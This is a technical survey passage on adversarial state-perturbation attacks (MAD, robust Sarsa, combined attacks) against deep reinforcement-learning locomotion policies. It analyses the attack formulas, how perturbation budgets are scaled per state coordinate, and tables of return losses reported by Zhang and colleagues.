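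In the linear example, the two readings lead to very different attacks. If β is an inverse temperature, the noise added to each coordinate of the gradient has a standard deviation of √(2/(10⁻⁵ × 0.0075)), or about 5,200. No coordinate of the gradient exceeds 1.8 inside the box, so the sign of each step is almost random. Ten such steps typically leave a coordinate about 0.3ε from its true value, and random noise over the full box would usually move it further. If β is a temperature, the standard deviation is √(2 × 10⁻⁵/0.0075), or about 0.05. Noise of this size is enough to determine the first direction, but it has little influence once the search is well away from the true state.

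Measured returns are evidence against the coin-toss reading of the attack itself. Zhang, Chen and colleagues report in *ATLA robust RL*, a guide to their later code, that the MAD attack lowers the return of a vanilla PPO policy on Ant from over 5,000 to about 1,500, while random noise with the same budget leaves it above 5,000. Neither this guide nor the one for the DDPG code gives the attack's β, so anyone who wants to reproduce the attack exactly has to take the value from the source files. An implementation that follows the printed formula with β = 10⁻⁵ would be far too weak and would make policies look more robust than they are.

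### What the attack needs and what it leaves out

The MAD attack uses only the policy network, so it works the same way on PPO, TRPO and DDPG, and its strength does not depend on the quality of a critic. It also takes little compute. Each search step needs one forward and one backward pass through the network, so ten steps on the Hopper network of about 5,000 weights take roughly 100,000 multiplications.

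An attacker without access to the weights can use a related method, the Snooping attack of Inkawhich and colleagues, which is included in the released code. It trains a second network to imitate the victim policy by observing it, then takes gradients through that network. Zhang and colleagues report a return of about 3,000 under this attack on the Ant policy just mentioned, so it does less damage than taking gradients through the victim policy itself.

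The MAD attack uses no information about reward. In the linear example, suppose that the first motor hardly affects the robot's balance and that the harm grows with the square of the error in the second. The attack still chooses one of the corners with a divergence of 0.102, where the second command is off by 0.0375. At the other two corners the error is 0.1125, which would do nine times the harm. The divergence is also the same at (ε, −ε) and (−ε, ε), so the attack's choice between them depends on the noise in the first step. One of them drives the first motor harder and the other holds it back, and for a walking robot one of these may be harmless.

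The weighting by Σ⁻¹ causes another problem with PPO. The covariance Σ describes the random variation that the policy used to explore during training. Zhang and colleagues switch this variation off in their test commands, so the robot always carries out the mean action. Σ then has no effect on how the robot moves, but it still affects which false reading the attack selects. If the first motor's variance in the example were more than four times the second's, the attack would select the other pair of corners, even though the robot would respond to each reading in the same way. Motor limits can also distort the selection. The mean of a Gaussian policy can lie outside the motor's range, and moving it from 1.5 to 2 increases the divergence even if the motor can deliver no more than 1.

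Finally, the attack optimizes for one control step at a time. *State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) criticizes white-box attacks based on local gradients in general for treating each state-action pair as independent, and so failing to disrupt the reward that accumulates over a long period. Unlike the critic-guided attack, the MAD attack uses no estimate of future return, so it can topple a robot only if the large action changes it chooses separately at each step happen to add up to a fall.

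How much this matters varies between policies. On Ant, the PPO policy loses less to the MAD attack than to the robust Sarsa attack. But Zhang, Chen and colleagues report in *SA DDPG* that the MAD attack cuts the return of a DDPG policy on the same task from about 1,500 to below 200, at least as low as robust Sarsa does with its default settings. A second NeurIPS reviewer of Zhang and colleagues asked why policies trained to keep their action changes small do worse under robust Sarsa than under the attack that maximizes those changes. The linear example suggests that this happens because such training shrinks the action changes but does not remove them, and an attacker with a usable estimate of return can pick the most damaging of those that remain.

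## The robust Sarsa attack, 2020

The robust Sarsa (RS) attack uses the same search as the critic-guided attack but with a different critic. Zhang and colleagues note that the victim policy is fixed after training, so an attacker can run it in the simulator, record the rewards, and fit a new Q network to it. This gives the attacker a Q network for PPO and TRPO, which do not learn one during training. It also means that an attack on DDPG no longer depends on the quality of the training critic.

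### Fitting a critic to the frozen policy

Sarsa is a reinforcement-learning method from 1994, named after the five items in each of its data records: state, action, reward, next state and next action. The attacker collects N such records (sᵢ, aᵢ, rᵢ, s′ᵢ, a′ᵢ) and adjusts the critic to minimize

L_TD = Σ [ rᵢ + γQ(s′ᵢ, a′ᵢ) − Q(sᵢ, aᵢ) ]²

The expression in brackets, the temporal-difference error, is the difference between two estimates of the same future return. The first, Q(sᵢ, aᵢ), is made before the step, and the second, rᵢ + γQ(s′ᵢ, a′ᵢ), is made one step later, when the reward rᵢ is known. Suppose the critic first predicts 210, the robot earns 3, and the critic then predicts 200. With γ = 0.99, the later estimate is 3 + 198 = 201, so the error is −9 and its square adds 81 to the loss. Training brings the two estimates closer together. Over many updates, the low value of a fall spreads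 back to the steps that led to it.

The next action a′ᵢ is the one the victim actually takes, so the critic learns the value of the victim's own behaviour, including its mistakes. The victim's policy is frozen, which makes its value easier to estimate. DDPG's training critic also estimates the value of the current policy, but that policy keeps changing, and many of the up to one million stored transitions the critic learns from come from older versions. Some Q-learning methods train two networks for stability, but Zhang and colleagues found that one was enough in most settings and usually converged faster.

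### Why accurate values are not enough

The attack needs the slope of Q with respect to the action, and the temporal-difference loss may not determine it. When a deterministic policy such as DDPG's generates the data, each state appears with only one action, π(s). Take any critic Q and add a term that is zero at that action:

Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) + h(s) · (a − π(s))

Q′ has the same loss as Q for every choice of h, because the loss evaluates the critic only at the actions the policy took. But the slope of Q′ at π(s) differs from that of Q by h(s), which can be any number. More data of the same kind would not determine the slope. The slope the attacker gets depends on the network's random starting weights and on how the network generalizes between states.

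PPO and TRPO draw their actions at random, so their rollouts contain some variation around the mean action. This variation is only weak evidence of an action's effect, because the robot almost never returns to exactly the same state. The network has to compare different actions in similar states, and a slightly different torque applied for 8 milliseconds may change the return less than the difference between the states does.

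Zhang and colleagues describe the problem as a critic that is not robust, like the one with the ripple in the earlier one-dimensional example.

### The robustness penalty

Their solution is to add a second term to the loss:

L_RS = L_TD + λ · Σ max ( Q(sᵢ, â) − Q(sᵢ, aᵢ) )²

The maximum is over all actions â in a small box around aᵢ. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a radius of 0.05 for actions scaled from 0 to 1, or a twentieth of each motor's range in either direction. The penalty is large if the estimated value changes sharply anywhere in the box, and λ sets the penalty's weight.

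In the earlier example, the true value of action a is −3 − (a − 2)² and the policy chooses a = 1. With a radius of 0.05, the penalty is 0.0105 for a critic that matches this curve and 0.0226 for the critic with the ripple. The penalty therefore favours the smooth critic, whose slope has the correct sign.

The loss favours a completely flat critic even more. If the policy and the physics are deterministic, the critic Q(s, a) = V(s), which ignores the action, makes both terms of the loss zero and gives the attacker no direction to follow. The attack works only if the actions in the data vary somewhat, or if training stops before reaching this solution.

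A simplified calculation shows how λ and the variation in the data interact. Suppose there is one motor, the actions in the data vary around the policy's choice with standard deviation σ, the box has radius ρ, and the true slope is g*. If the critic is linear in the action and the data give the correct value of every action taken, the best slope g minimizes σ²(g − g*)² + λρ²g², so

g = g* · σ² / (σ² + λρ²)

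For σ = 0.1, ρ = 0.05 and a true slope of 2, the fitted slope is 1.6 at λ = 1 and 0.57 at λ = 10. The slope shrinks but keeps its sign, and the signed-gradient step uses only the sign. In a real network, however, errors elsewhere in the fit can easily give a very small slope the wrong sign. With several motors, the penalty can also remove the weaker slopes and leave the stronger ones, which changes the direction of the attack. Too small a λ leaves the ripples in place. Zhang and colleagues try several values of λ and keep the critic that produces the lowest attack return, but they give no rule for choosing λ.

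Zhang and colleagues minimize an upper bound on the maximum inside the penalty, which they get from convex relaxation, rather than computing the maximum exactly. The form of this method that takes the least computation, interval bound propagation, tracks the lowest and highest possible output of every unit in the network. Its bounds can be very loose. For example, if two units always have the same output, somewhere between 0 and 0.05, their difference is always 0, but the interval method allows anything from −0.05 to 0.05. Zhang and colleagues combine interval bounds with a backward pass, which gives tighter bounds and takes a few times as much computation as evaluating the network. They also start with a radius of 0, where the penalty is zero, and increase it gradually, so the critic can begin to learn values before it has to be smooth.

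### The full procedure

The attack has a fitting stage (steps 1 to 5) and a search stage (step 6), which the attacker repeats for each value of λ:

1. Give the critic Q_RS random weights and choose λ and the final radius of the action box.
2. Run the frozen policy and record a batch of N transitions (s, a, r, s′, a′).
3. Compute the temporal-difference loss for the batch.
4. Compute an upper bound on the penalty for the current radius.
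5. Adjust the critic's weights to reduce the loss plus λ times the bound. Increase the radius according to the schedule and return to step 2 until the training steps run out.
6. Freeze the critic and attack the policy. At each control step, start from ŝ₀ = s and repeat K times: ŝₖ₊₁ = clip( ŝₖ − η · sign(∇Q_RS(s, π(ŝₖ))), s − ε, s + ε ).
7. Repeat the procedure with other values of λ and report the lowest average return.

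The gradient in step 6 is the corrected one, which holds the true state fixed. *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* (2022) uses the same form and gives the further reason that a Q network may generalize poorly to states it has not seen. The same reason applies to robust Sarsa, because its critic learns only from states the robot has reached.

Like the training critic, the fitted critic does not account for later perturbations. It may also have been fitted to little data from the awkward postures that repeated false readings push the robot into.

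### Results with and without the penalty

Zhang and colleagues tested the penalty by running the attack with two critics, the penalized one and one fitted by the temporal-difference loss alone ("plain Sarsa" below), over 50 episodes each. The defended policies are the versions of SA-PPO and SA-DDPG trained with convex relaxation to limit how much their actions change inside B(s). Lower returns mean a stronger attack.

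| Algorithm and task | Vanilla policy, plain Sarsa | Vanilla policy, robust Sarsa | Defended policy, plain Sarsa | Defended policy, robust Sarsa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, Hopper | 2757 | 779 | 3015 | 1236 |
| PPO, Walker2d | 2225 | 914 | 3701 | 2168 |
| PPO, Humanoid | 716 | 1036 | 6241 | 4707 |
| DDPG, Ant | 700 | 336 | 2380 | 1820 |
| DDPG, Hopper | 1362 | 606 | 1323 | 1258 |
| DDPG, InvertedPendulum | 1000 | 92 | 1000 | 1000 |
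| DDPG, Reacher | −24.1 | −21.7 | −11.7 | −11.4 |
| DDPG, Walker2d | 951 | 959 | 3200 | 1986 |

On Hopper, plain Sarsa reduces the vanilla PPO policy's normal return of 3168 by 13 per cent, and robust Sarsa reduces it by 75 per cent. The robust attack is also more consistent, with a standard deviation in returns of 33, compared with 604 for plain Sarsa. On Walker2d the standard deviations are 54 and 1439, so plain Sarsa probably ended some episodes early and had little effect on others.

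For Hopper, the ablation table lists a budget of 0.05, but the main results table gives the same robust Sarsa returns for a budget of 0.075, so one of the labels must be wrong. If the plain attack ran at 0.05 and the robust one at 0.075, the comparison overstates the benefit of the penalty.

The comparison may also favour robust Sarsa by giving it more attempts. Its figures come from the best of several values of λ, whereas plain Sarsa has no λ to tune, and Zhang and colleagues do not report fitting several plain critics with different random starts. The extra attempts could explain some of the improvement, but are unlikely to explain all of it, since the improvement appears on most of the tasks.

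On Humanoid, the penalty weakened the attack on the vanilla PPO policy. The gap of 320 points is about five times its standard error, so chance differences between test episodes do not explain it, though an unlucky critic fit might. The plain attack cut the return to 716, below the 884 that the main results table gives for the best attack on this policy. That table omits plain Sarsa, and Zhang and colleagues evidently did not try λ = 0 for the robust version, or their selection rule would have picked it. The policy earns 5271 without an attack, so the largest measured loss is 86 per cent, rather than the 83 per cent implied by the main table. This is the only policy in the ablation whose return under plain Sarsa is lower than under its reported best attack.

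For DDPG, the penalty clearly strengthened the attack on Ant, on the vanilla Hopper and InvertedPendulum policies, and on the defended Walker2d policy. It made no difference on the defended InvertedPendulum policy, which kept its full return of 1000 under both attacks. The gaps on the defended Hopper, vanilla Walker2d and defended Reacher policies are within the variation between episodes. Plain Sarsa did slightly more damage on the vanilla Reacher policy.

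On InvertedPendulum, robust Sarsa makes the vanilla policy drop the pole after about 92 steps in every episode, with a standard deviation of 1. This is surprising because the policy never drops the pole without an attack, so its rollouts contain no failures from which a critic could learn which pushes are dangerous. One possible explanation is that the smoother critic's slope keeps the same sign from state to state, so the attacker pushes the cart steadily in one direction. With a plain critic, the slope may change sign often, so that the pushes partly cancel.

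### Why it usually beats the MAD attack

When a NeurIPS reviewer raised this question, the researchers answered that MAD is myopic, whereas an action-value function by definition identifies the action that reduces the cumulative reward most.

Strictly, that holds only for an exact Q function and an attack that lasts one step. The ablation suggests that both an estimate of return and a usable gradient matter. On Walker2d, the vanilla PPO policy's return is 4469 under the MAD attack and 2225 under even plain Sarsa. But an estimate of return with unreliable gradients can be less useful than no estimate. On Hopper, MAD lowers the return to 1505 and plain Sarsa only to 2757, and an attacker needs the penalized critic to do better than MAD.

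Robust Sarsa does not necessarily find the worst false readings, even where it beats MAD. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this on Ant and HalfCheetah. Robust Sarsa makes the robots stop moving, which cuts their return to less than a tenth of normal but leaves it positive. An adversary trained by reinforcement learning makes them move backwards, which gives a large negative return.

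### Combining the critic with the action difference

Zhang and colleagues also combine the two attacks into one, RS+MAD, which searches B(s) for the false state that minimizes

L(ŝ) = α · Q_RS(s, π(ŝ)) − (1 − α) · D_KL( π(·|s), π(·|ŝ) )

The first term favours actions with a low estimated value, and the second favours actions far from the original one. The loss is the same as robust Sarsa's at α = 1 and MAD's at α = 0. Combining the terms can help because the critic usually has a nonzero gradient at the true state, where the gradient of the KL divergence is zero, and the divergence provides a direction where the critic is almost flat.

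Zhang and colleagues advise choosing α so that the two terms are roughly balanced. They add that α is typically close to 1 because Q can be much larger than the divergence. In the formula as printed, however, a larger Q requires a smaller α. An α close to 1 can still balance the terms, because adding a constant to Q changes no gradient and only the variation within the box affects the search. If Q varies by 0.2 within the box and the divergence by 10, α = 0.98 balances them at about 0.2 each, even if Q itself is in the hundreds. This may well be the usual situation, because the robustness penalty flattens the critic.

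As with λ, they try several values of α and report the lowest return. The combined attack (RS+MAD) is slightly stronger than robust Sarsa on the vanilla PPO policy for Hopper, lowering the return to 734 rather than 779. It can also be much weaker, as on two DDPG policies. The vanilla DDPG policy for InvertedPendulum earns 92 under robust Sarsa but a full 1000 under RS+MAD, the same as under MAD alone. The DDPG policy for Hopper earns 606 under robust Sarsa and 2056 under RS+MAD.

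The combined attack could not have come out so much worse if α = 1 had been among the values tried, with the same critic and search. The values tried must have given the divergence enough weight to override the critic. On InvertedPendulum, which has one motor, the divergence is the same for equal pushes to the left and right, so maximizing it can replace a consistent direction with an arbitrary one. An evaluation that uses RS+MAD should therefore also report robust Sarsa separately.

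### Cost and fairness

Robust Sarsa requires more access than the MAD attack. The attacker has to run the victim many times before the attack begins, and must observe the reward at every step or know the reward function. Both are easy in a simulator. On a physical robot, the attacker would need a long record of its operation and a measure of how well it performed. Fitting the critic doesn't require the policy's weights, and Zhang and colleagues point out that an attacker who could alter the motor commands directly could use the critic without them. An attack on the state vector still requires the weights, because the gradient passes through the policy network.

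Once the critic is fitted, each search step takes about as much computation as in the critic-guided attack. Most of the extra computation is in the fitting, which the attacker repeats for every λ and every victim policy. The attacker then runs a set of test episodes for each critic. An attacker whose victim comes with a Q network may prefer to skip the fitting. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attacks a HalfCheetah policy trained with soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that trains a Gaussian policy together with a Q network. It uses a Q network trained on unperturbed observations to find the most harmful direction. This avoids the separate fit, but the measured robustness again depends on how good the training critic's slopes are.

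Robust Sarsa still depends on a critic. Zhang and colleagues call the attack "critic-independent" because it does not use the critic from training, but it fits its own, and a poor fit or a badly chosen λ can make a fragile policy look robust. It therefore makes sense to fit several critics and report the strongest attack, as a real attacker who could test them would also use the strongest. But a comparison between policies is fair only if each is attacked with the same number of candidate critics, and a comparison between attacks should take into account that MAD has no critic to tune.

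Choosing the lowest of several averages also biases the result downwards. One version of SA-PPO on Walker2d has a mean return of 2606 under robust Sarsa with a standard deviation of 1256, so an average over 50 episodes has a standard error of about 178. If six critics were equally strong, the lowest of their averages would be expected to fall about 225 points below the true value. For the vanilla policy on Hopper, where the standard deviation is 33, the same calculation gives a bias of only 6 points. An evaluator can avoid the bias by choosing the critic on one set of episodes and measuring the attack return on another.

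## How the budget is scaled for each state dimension

Every attack described so far searches the box B(s), so the damage depends on the size of the box, which depends on both ε and how experimenters scale each coordinate. Suppose that during normal walking a joint angle has a standard deviation of 0.2 rad, a joint velocity 3 rad/s and a contact force 50 N. (These figures and those in later examples are illustrative.) If an attacker may change every raw number by up to 0.05, the error in the angle can reach 25 per cent of its standard deviation, but the errors in the velocity and the force can reach only 1.7 and 0.1 per cent of theirs, so the attack would work almost entirely through the angles.

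Experimenters therefore usually give each coordinate its own allowance:

|ŝᵢ − sᵢ| ≤ ε · cᵢ

The scale cᵢ can be the coordinate's range or its standard deviation. Setting every cᵢ to 1 leaves the budget in raw units.

### Ranges, standard deviations and raw units

Pattanaik and colleagues (2017) scaled each state coordinate to run from 0 to 1, so the scale factor cᵢ is the range of coordinate i. They limited the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation, so a larger change to one coordinate leaves less room to change the others. With the limit of 0.03 from their Hopper training, an attacker could move one coordinate by 3 per cent of its range, or all 11 by 0.9 per cent each.

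Their random-noise attack can exceed this limit. The printed algorithm multiplies ε by random numbers between −0.5 and 0.5 and adds the result to the state, so with n coordinates the perturbation can be as long as ε√n/2. This maximum equals ε on cart-pole, which has four coordinates, but it would be 1.66ε on Hopper.

Scaling by range also requires a minimum and maximum for each coordinate. Gymnasium lists no finite limits for Hopper's readings, so an experimenter has to choose the range or take it from recorded data. One violent fall in that data can widen the range and make the attack physically larger at every step.

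In 2020, Zhang and colleagues used a box with cᵢ set to the standard deviation, σᵢ, which is less sensitive to a single extreme reading. At ε = 0.075, the joint angle in the example can shift by up to 0.015 rad (just under one degree), the velocity by 0.225 rad/s and the force by 3.75 N. Subtracting the mean from each coordinate doesn't change these limits, because the mean cancels in the difference between the false and true readings. The scaling also largely resolves Mandlekar and colleagues' objection to the signed-gradient step, because equal steps in every coordinate no longer mix units.

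How the 2017 and 2020 budgets compare depends on the ratio of each coordinate's range to its standard deviation. At ε = 0.075, the longest perturbation in Hopper's box has a Euclidean length of 0.25 standard deviations. This equals the 2017 limit of 0.03 if every coordinate's range is 8.3 times its standard deviation. The narrower the ranges, the larger the 2020 budget is relative to the 2017 one.

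A more recent attack, from *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), limits the change in each coordinate in raw units, before the victim normalizes its input. The victims control simulated cars and drones, so the results do not carry over to MuJoCo locomotion, but the use of raw units could. Raw units suit this attacker, who has only recordings of safe behaviour and cannot read the victim's normalization statistics. They also mean that two victims on the same task face the same maximum physical error, whatever their training.

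Setting the budget in raw units brings back the problem of unequal coordinates and still requires a separate budget for each environment. Fan and colleagues used 0.05, 0.10 and 0.20 on most tasks in the Bullet physics simulator, 0.01 to 0.05 on one drone task, and 0.003 to 0.007 in a driving simulator. The largest budget is nearly 70 times the smallest. Testing three budgets per victim does make the conclusions less dependent on any single choice. Their attack caused more safety violations than any rival attack with the same access in 12 of the 15 combinations of environment and budget.

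### Where the code applies the budget

PPO programs commonly normalize the state themselves. During training they keep a running mean mᵢ and standard deviation σᵢ for every coordinate, and the policy network reads

xᵢ = (sᵢ − mᵢ) / σᵢ

An attacker can then add up to ε directly to each xᵢ. For DDPG, Zhang and colleagues took the standard deviations from states that the vanilla policy visited without an attack. Their PPO and DDPG experiments use separate code, and the DDPG code is built on the DeepRL library, so the two may treat the state differently.

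Many PPO programs also clip the normalized values, often at −10 and 10. This matters for coordinates that are usually near zero and occasionally very large. Suppose a contact force is 100 N in one step out of 200 and zero otherwise. Its standard deviation is 7.1 N, so the impact has a normalized value of 14.1, which the program clips to 10. If the attacker changes the normalized value by 0.15 before clipping, the network still receives 10 and the attack on that coordinate has no effect. If the attacker acts after clipping, the network can receive anything from 9.85 to 10.15, including values above 10, which never occurred in training.

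The guide to the PPO code that Zhang and colleagues released in 2021 documents one budget setting per task, `--attack-eps`, and none for individual coordinates. It does not describe state normalization or clipping, so anyone porting the attack has to find the order of these operations in the source code. The running normalization statistics must stay fixed during the test, because otherwise the physical size of ε changes from step to step and the false readings may alter the statistics.

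### The budgets and how researchers chose them

The table lists the budgets from the 2020 experiments and from the 2021 paper in which Zhang and colleagues introduced their trained adversary. The last column is ε√n, the Euclidean length of a perturbation that uses the whole budget in each of the n coordinates.

| Task | n | ε in 2020 | ε in 2021 | Greatest length, in normalized units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
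| Walker2d | 17 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.21 |
| Hopper | 11 | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.25 |
| InvertedPendulum | 4 | 0.3 | – | 0.60 |
| HalfCheetah | 17 | – | 0.15 | 0.62 |
| Humanoid | 376 | 0.075 | – | 1.45 |
| Ant | 111 | 0.2 | 0.15 | 2.11 (2020), 1.58 (2021) |
| Reacher | 11 | 1.5 | – | 4.97 |

The 2020 paper gives two budgets for its robust Sarsa results on Hopper, 0.05 and 0.075. Later results suggest that 0.075 is correct. In 2021, Zhang and colleagues used that budget on a vanilla policy with almost the same normal return as the 2020 paper's policy and measured a return of 794, close to the earlier 779.

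In 2021 Zhang and colleagues said only that they set their budgets "similarly" to the earlier ones, although the budget for Ant was a quarter lower for PPO in 2021 than for DDPG in 2020. The values suggest that the researchers adjusted the budget for each task until the attacks did noticeable damage. Sensor accuracy could hardly explain why the budget allows an error of 1.5 standard deviations in Reacher but only 0.05 in Walker2d.

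A budget of 1.5 standard deviations is large. If a coordinate is normally distributed and at its mean, the attacker can change it to any value in the central 87 per cent of its distribution. Reacher's state vector includes the target's position, so the attacker can give the policy a substantially different target position. Such an attack tests whether the arm can function without correct information about the target more than it tests whether the network overreacts to small errors.

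A large ε can still allow only a small physical error. A policy that balances the InvertedPendulum well may keep the pole so still that its angle has a standard deviation of 0.01 rad. An ε of 0.3 then allows an error of up to 0.003 rad, one fifth of the error allowed for the joint angle in the earlier example, where ε is 0.075.

Adjusting the budget to the task is reasonable for comparing defences, because an attack that barely affects a vanilla policy leaves a defence little to improve. But results under such budgets cannot show which robot is the most fragile, because in 2020 the attacker's normalized budget was four times as large on Ant as on Walker2d.

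### Readings that hardly ever change

Dividing by the standard deviation works badly for coordinates that are constant or nearly constant. Humanoid's state vector, for example, includes the masses of the body parts, which never change. One of the 11 numbers in Reacher's state vector is the vertical distance between fingertip and target, which is always zero because the arm moves in a plane.

A coordinate that stays constant in training has σᵢ = 0, so an attacker limited to changing each raw coordinate by εσᵢ cannot change it, but one limited to changing each normalized coordinate by ε can change it as much as any other. To avoid dividing by zero, programs usually add a tiny constant to σᵢ, perhaps 10⁻⁸. A normalized change of 0.075 in this coordinate then corresponds to a raw change of less than a billionth, yet the network receives 0.075 on an input that was always zero in training.

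Inputs that stay constant during training keep their random starting weights, so perturbing them can have a substantial effect. Suppose that all 84 contact forces in Ant are constant and that a hidden unit's starting weights are drawn uniformly between −0.095 and 0.095, a common default for 111 inputs. At ε = 0.15, an attacker who matches the sign of every weight can shift the unit's input by about 0.60 through the constant coordinates alone. If the other 27 coordinates also have their starting weights and are uncorrelated, the unit's input would normally vary with a standard deviation of only about 0.28. This comparison is only rough, because training changes the weights on those 27 coordinates and the attacker cannot push every unit in its most harmful direction at once.

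The 2021 results for Ant probably do not have this problem, because the code guide by Zhang and colleagues requires MuJoCo 1.5, and contact forces stuck at zero were reported for later releases of the Python interface. If new Ant policies are trained with an affected release, the attacker can perturb 84 inputs that carry no information, at the same nominal budget.

A coordinate that rarely changes causes a milder version of the same problem. For the example contact force, which is almost always zero, a budget of 0.15 allows a false reading of about 1 N at any time, even when the foot is in the air. The real sensor may never produce such a reading, because it jumps directly from zero to a large value.

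### Whose standard deviation?

The standard deviation of a joint velocity depends on how the robot moves, and so on the policy as well as the robot. If each PPO policy uses its own statistics, the same ε can allow different physical errors for two policies on the same task. At ε = 0.075, an attack can shift a velocity by up to 0.225 rad/s under a policy where its standard deviation is 3 rad/s, but only 0.15 rad/s under one where it is 2 rad/s.

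Using separate statistics for each policy could affect comparisons between vanilla and defended policies. In Zhang and colleagues' 2021 tests on HalfCheetah, the vanilla PPO policy earns 7117 without an attack and the SA-PPO policy earns 3632. Most of the reward on this task is for forward speed, so the defended robot runs at roughly half the speed, and its joint velocities probably vary less. A budget of 0.15 would then allow smaller physical errors for the defended policy, and part of its apparent robustness could come from a weaker attack. The experimenter can avoid this by taking the standard deviations from the vanilla policy, as for DDPG, and applying them to every policy on the task.

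Running statistics may include the early part of training, when the robot hardly moves, and this can enlarge the attacker's budget. For example, if a robot's forward speed averages 0 m/s in the first half of training and 3 m/s in the second, with a standard deviation of 0.3 m/s in each half, the standard deviation over the whole of training is 1.53 m/s. At ε = 0.075, the attacker may then misreport the speed by 0.115 m/s, about five times as much as if the statistics came from the finished policy alone. A policy that learned to run sooner would have different statistics and a different physical budget, even if it ended with the same gait.

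### Readings that contradict one another

The box bounds each coordinate separately, but the true readings are correlated. If two joint angles have a correlation of 0.95, the difference between their normalized values has a standard deviation of 0.32. An attacker with ε = 0.075 can raise one reading and lower the other, which changes the difference by 0.15, or 0.47 of its standard deviation. If the correlation is 0.999, the same attack changes the difference by 3.4 standard deviations, even though each reading still looks normal on its own.

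Gradient attacks can favor such combinations because a network may have weights whose effects cancel only in true states. Suppose a network has weights of 1 and −1 on two coordinates that are always equal in the true state. Their contributions cancel during training, so training creates no pressure to reduce either weight. If an attacker raises the first reading by ε and lowers the second by ε, their combined contribution changes by 2ε. Humanoid's state vector gives an attacker many such opportunities, because the simulator computes the inertia and velocity entries for the body parts from the same posture and motion that the first 45 entries describe.

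Some false states are impossible for any robot. Reacher's state vector contains the cosine and sine of each joint angle, whose squares must add up to 1. If all angles are equally common, each of these numbers has a standard deviation of 0.71. A budget of 1.5 standard deviations then lets the attacker change each number by 1.06, which is enough to raise a cosine from 1 to 2.

Successive readings can also be inconsistent with each other. With the illustrative figures from the start of the section, an attacker can report an angle that is 0.015 rad too high at one step of Hopper and 0.015 rad too low at the next. The steps are 8 milliseconds apart, so the reported angles imply a velocity that is wrong by 3.75 rad/s. The attacker can change the velocity reading by at most 0.225 rad/s, so a monitor that compared the change in angle with the reported velocity could easily detect the attack.

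Fan and colleagues keep every false reading within both the budget and the environment's permitted bounds. If the bounds are accurate, this rules out impossible values such as a cosine of 2, but two readings that are each within bounds can still contradict each other. Their attacker also fits a model of the physics that predicts the next observation from the current observation and action. The attack uses this model only to predict harm, but an attacker trying to avoid detection could use a similar one to reject implausible readings.

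Whether impossible states make an experiment unrealistic depends on what the false readings represent. An attacker who must evade a monitor needs consistent readings, so the box overstates what that attacker can do. But independent faults in separate sensors can easily produce readings that don't match any single posture.

### The same ε in longer state vectors

With a per-coordinate budget of ε = 0.075, the Euclidean length of a perturbation can reach 0.25 for Hopper and 1.45 for Humanoid, because the maximum length grows with the square root of the number of coordinates. An attacker on Humanoid would have to reduce the budget to 0.013 per coordinate to stay within Hopper's 0.25.

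If every coordinate varies, the length of the normalized state vector also grows with √n, from typically 3.3 for Hopper to 19.4 for Humanoid, so the perturbation is at most about 7.5 per cent of that length in both cases. The Humanoid attack is therefore not necessarily nearly six times as severe. Its severity depends on how the policy combines the coordinates. If the policy averages many copies of the same measurement, changing every copy by ε shifts the average by only ε, just as if there were a single measurement. But an attacker can make the changes add up when the coordinates have separate effects on the action.

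The number of state coordinates clearly affects how an attack compares with random noise. For a linear policy with one motor and n equally important coordinates, the worst perturbation in the box changes the motor command by an amount proportional to n, because all the errors act in the same direction. Independent uniform noise partly cancels, so its typical effect is proportional to √(n/3). The attack is therefore stronger by a factor of √(3n), about 6 for Hopper and 34 for Humanoid. A policy can tolerate random errors of a given size and still be vulnerable to chosen errors of the same size, and this gap can widen as the state vector gets longer.

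### Fewer sensors and measured errors

The 2017, 2020 and 2021 attacks can change every coordinate of the state vector, as can those of Fan and colleagues in both of their benchmarks. An attacker who intercepts the signal from one joint has less power. In the straight-line approximation, controlling k sensors reduces the predicted return by ε times the sum of the absolute slopes for those k coordinates. One sensor therefore gives an eleventh of the full effect if Hopper's 11 slopes are equal, but half if its slope is ten times as steep as each of the others. Results for the full box do not distinguish between these cases, so an engineer cannot tell from them whether protecting one sensor is worthwhile.

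Allowances based on measured sensor errors would be different. A joint encoder with 4,096 steps per turn has a resolution of about 0.0015 rad, roughly a tenth of the illustrative 0.015 rad error. That resolution is the same whether the robot stands or runs, but an allowance based on σᵢ grows as the motion becomes more vigorous.

The errors in angle and velocity would also depend on each other if the robot calculated its velocity from successive encoder readings. An angle error that reversed sign between readings 8 milliseconds apart would have to stay within 0.0009 rad to keep the velocity error within 0.225 rad/s. The standard-deviation budget allows an angle error almost 17 times as large. A budget derived from this sensor would therefore have to be much tighter for the angle or much looser for the velocity.

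## Return losses measured on PPO, DDPG and TRPO policies

Random noise usually reduces a locomotion policy's return by less than a tenth, while a gradient attack with the same budget can reduce it by three quarters or more. Zhang and colleagues measured both in 2020 on eight vanilla policies, three trained with PPO and five with DDPG. They separately perturbed each policy's state inputs with random noise and four attacks: critic-guided, MAD, robust Sarsa (RS) and the combined RS+MAD. Each figure is one frozen policy's average return over 50 episodes. To see how much the results depended on the training run, they also trained at least 15 PPO and 11 DDPG policies for each task.

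### Vanilla policies

| Policy | No attack | Random noise | Critic-guided | MAD | RS | RS+MAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, Hopper | 3168 | 2915 | 1799 | 1505 | 779 | 734 |
| PPO, Walker2d | 4620 | 4480 | 4589 | 4469 | 914 | 927 |
| PPO, Humanoid | 5271 | 5648 | 5495 | 1140 | 1036 | 884 |
| DDPG, Ant | 1487 | 1473 | 187 | 180 | 336 | 142 |
| DDPG, Hopper | 3302 | 3086 | 2504 | 2745 | 606 | 2056 |
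| DDPG, InvertedPendulum | 1000 | 1000 | 1000 | 1000 | 92 | 1000 |
| DDPG, Reacher | −4.4 | −8.7 | −24.4 | −27.7 | −21.7 | −27.9 |
| DDPG, Walker2d | 1870 | 1828 | 1301 | 1564 | 959 | 790 |

The three PPO policies' largest losses are 77 per cent of their return on Hopper, 80 per cent on Walker2d and 83 per cent on Humanoid. The DDPG policies lose between 58 per cent (Walker2d) and 91 per cent (InvertedPendulum), excluding Reacher, where returns are negative and a percentage means little.

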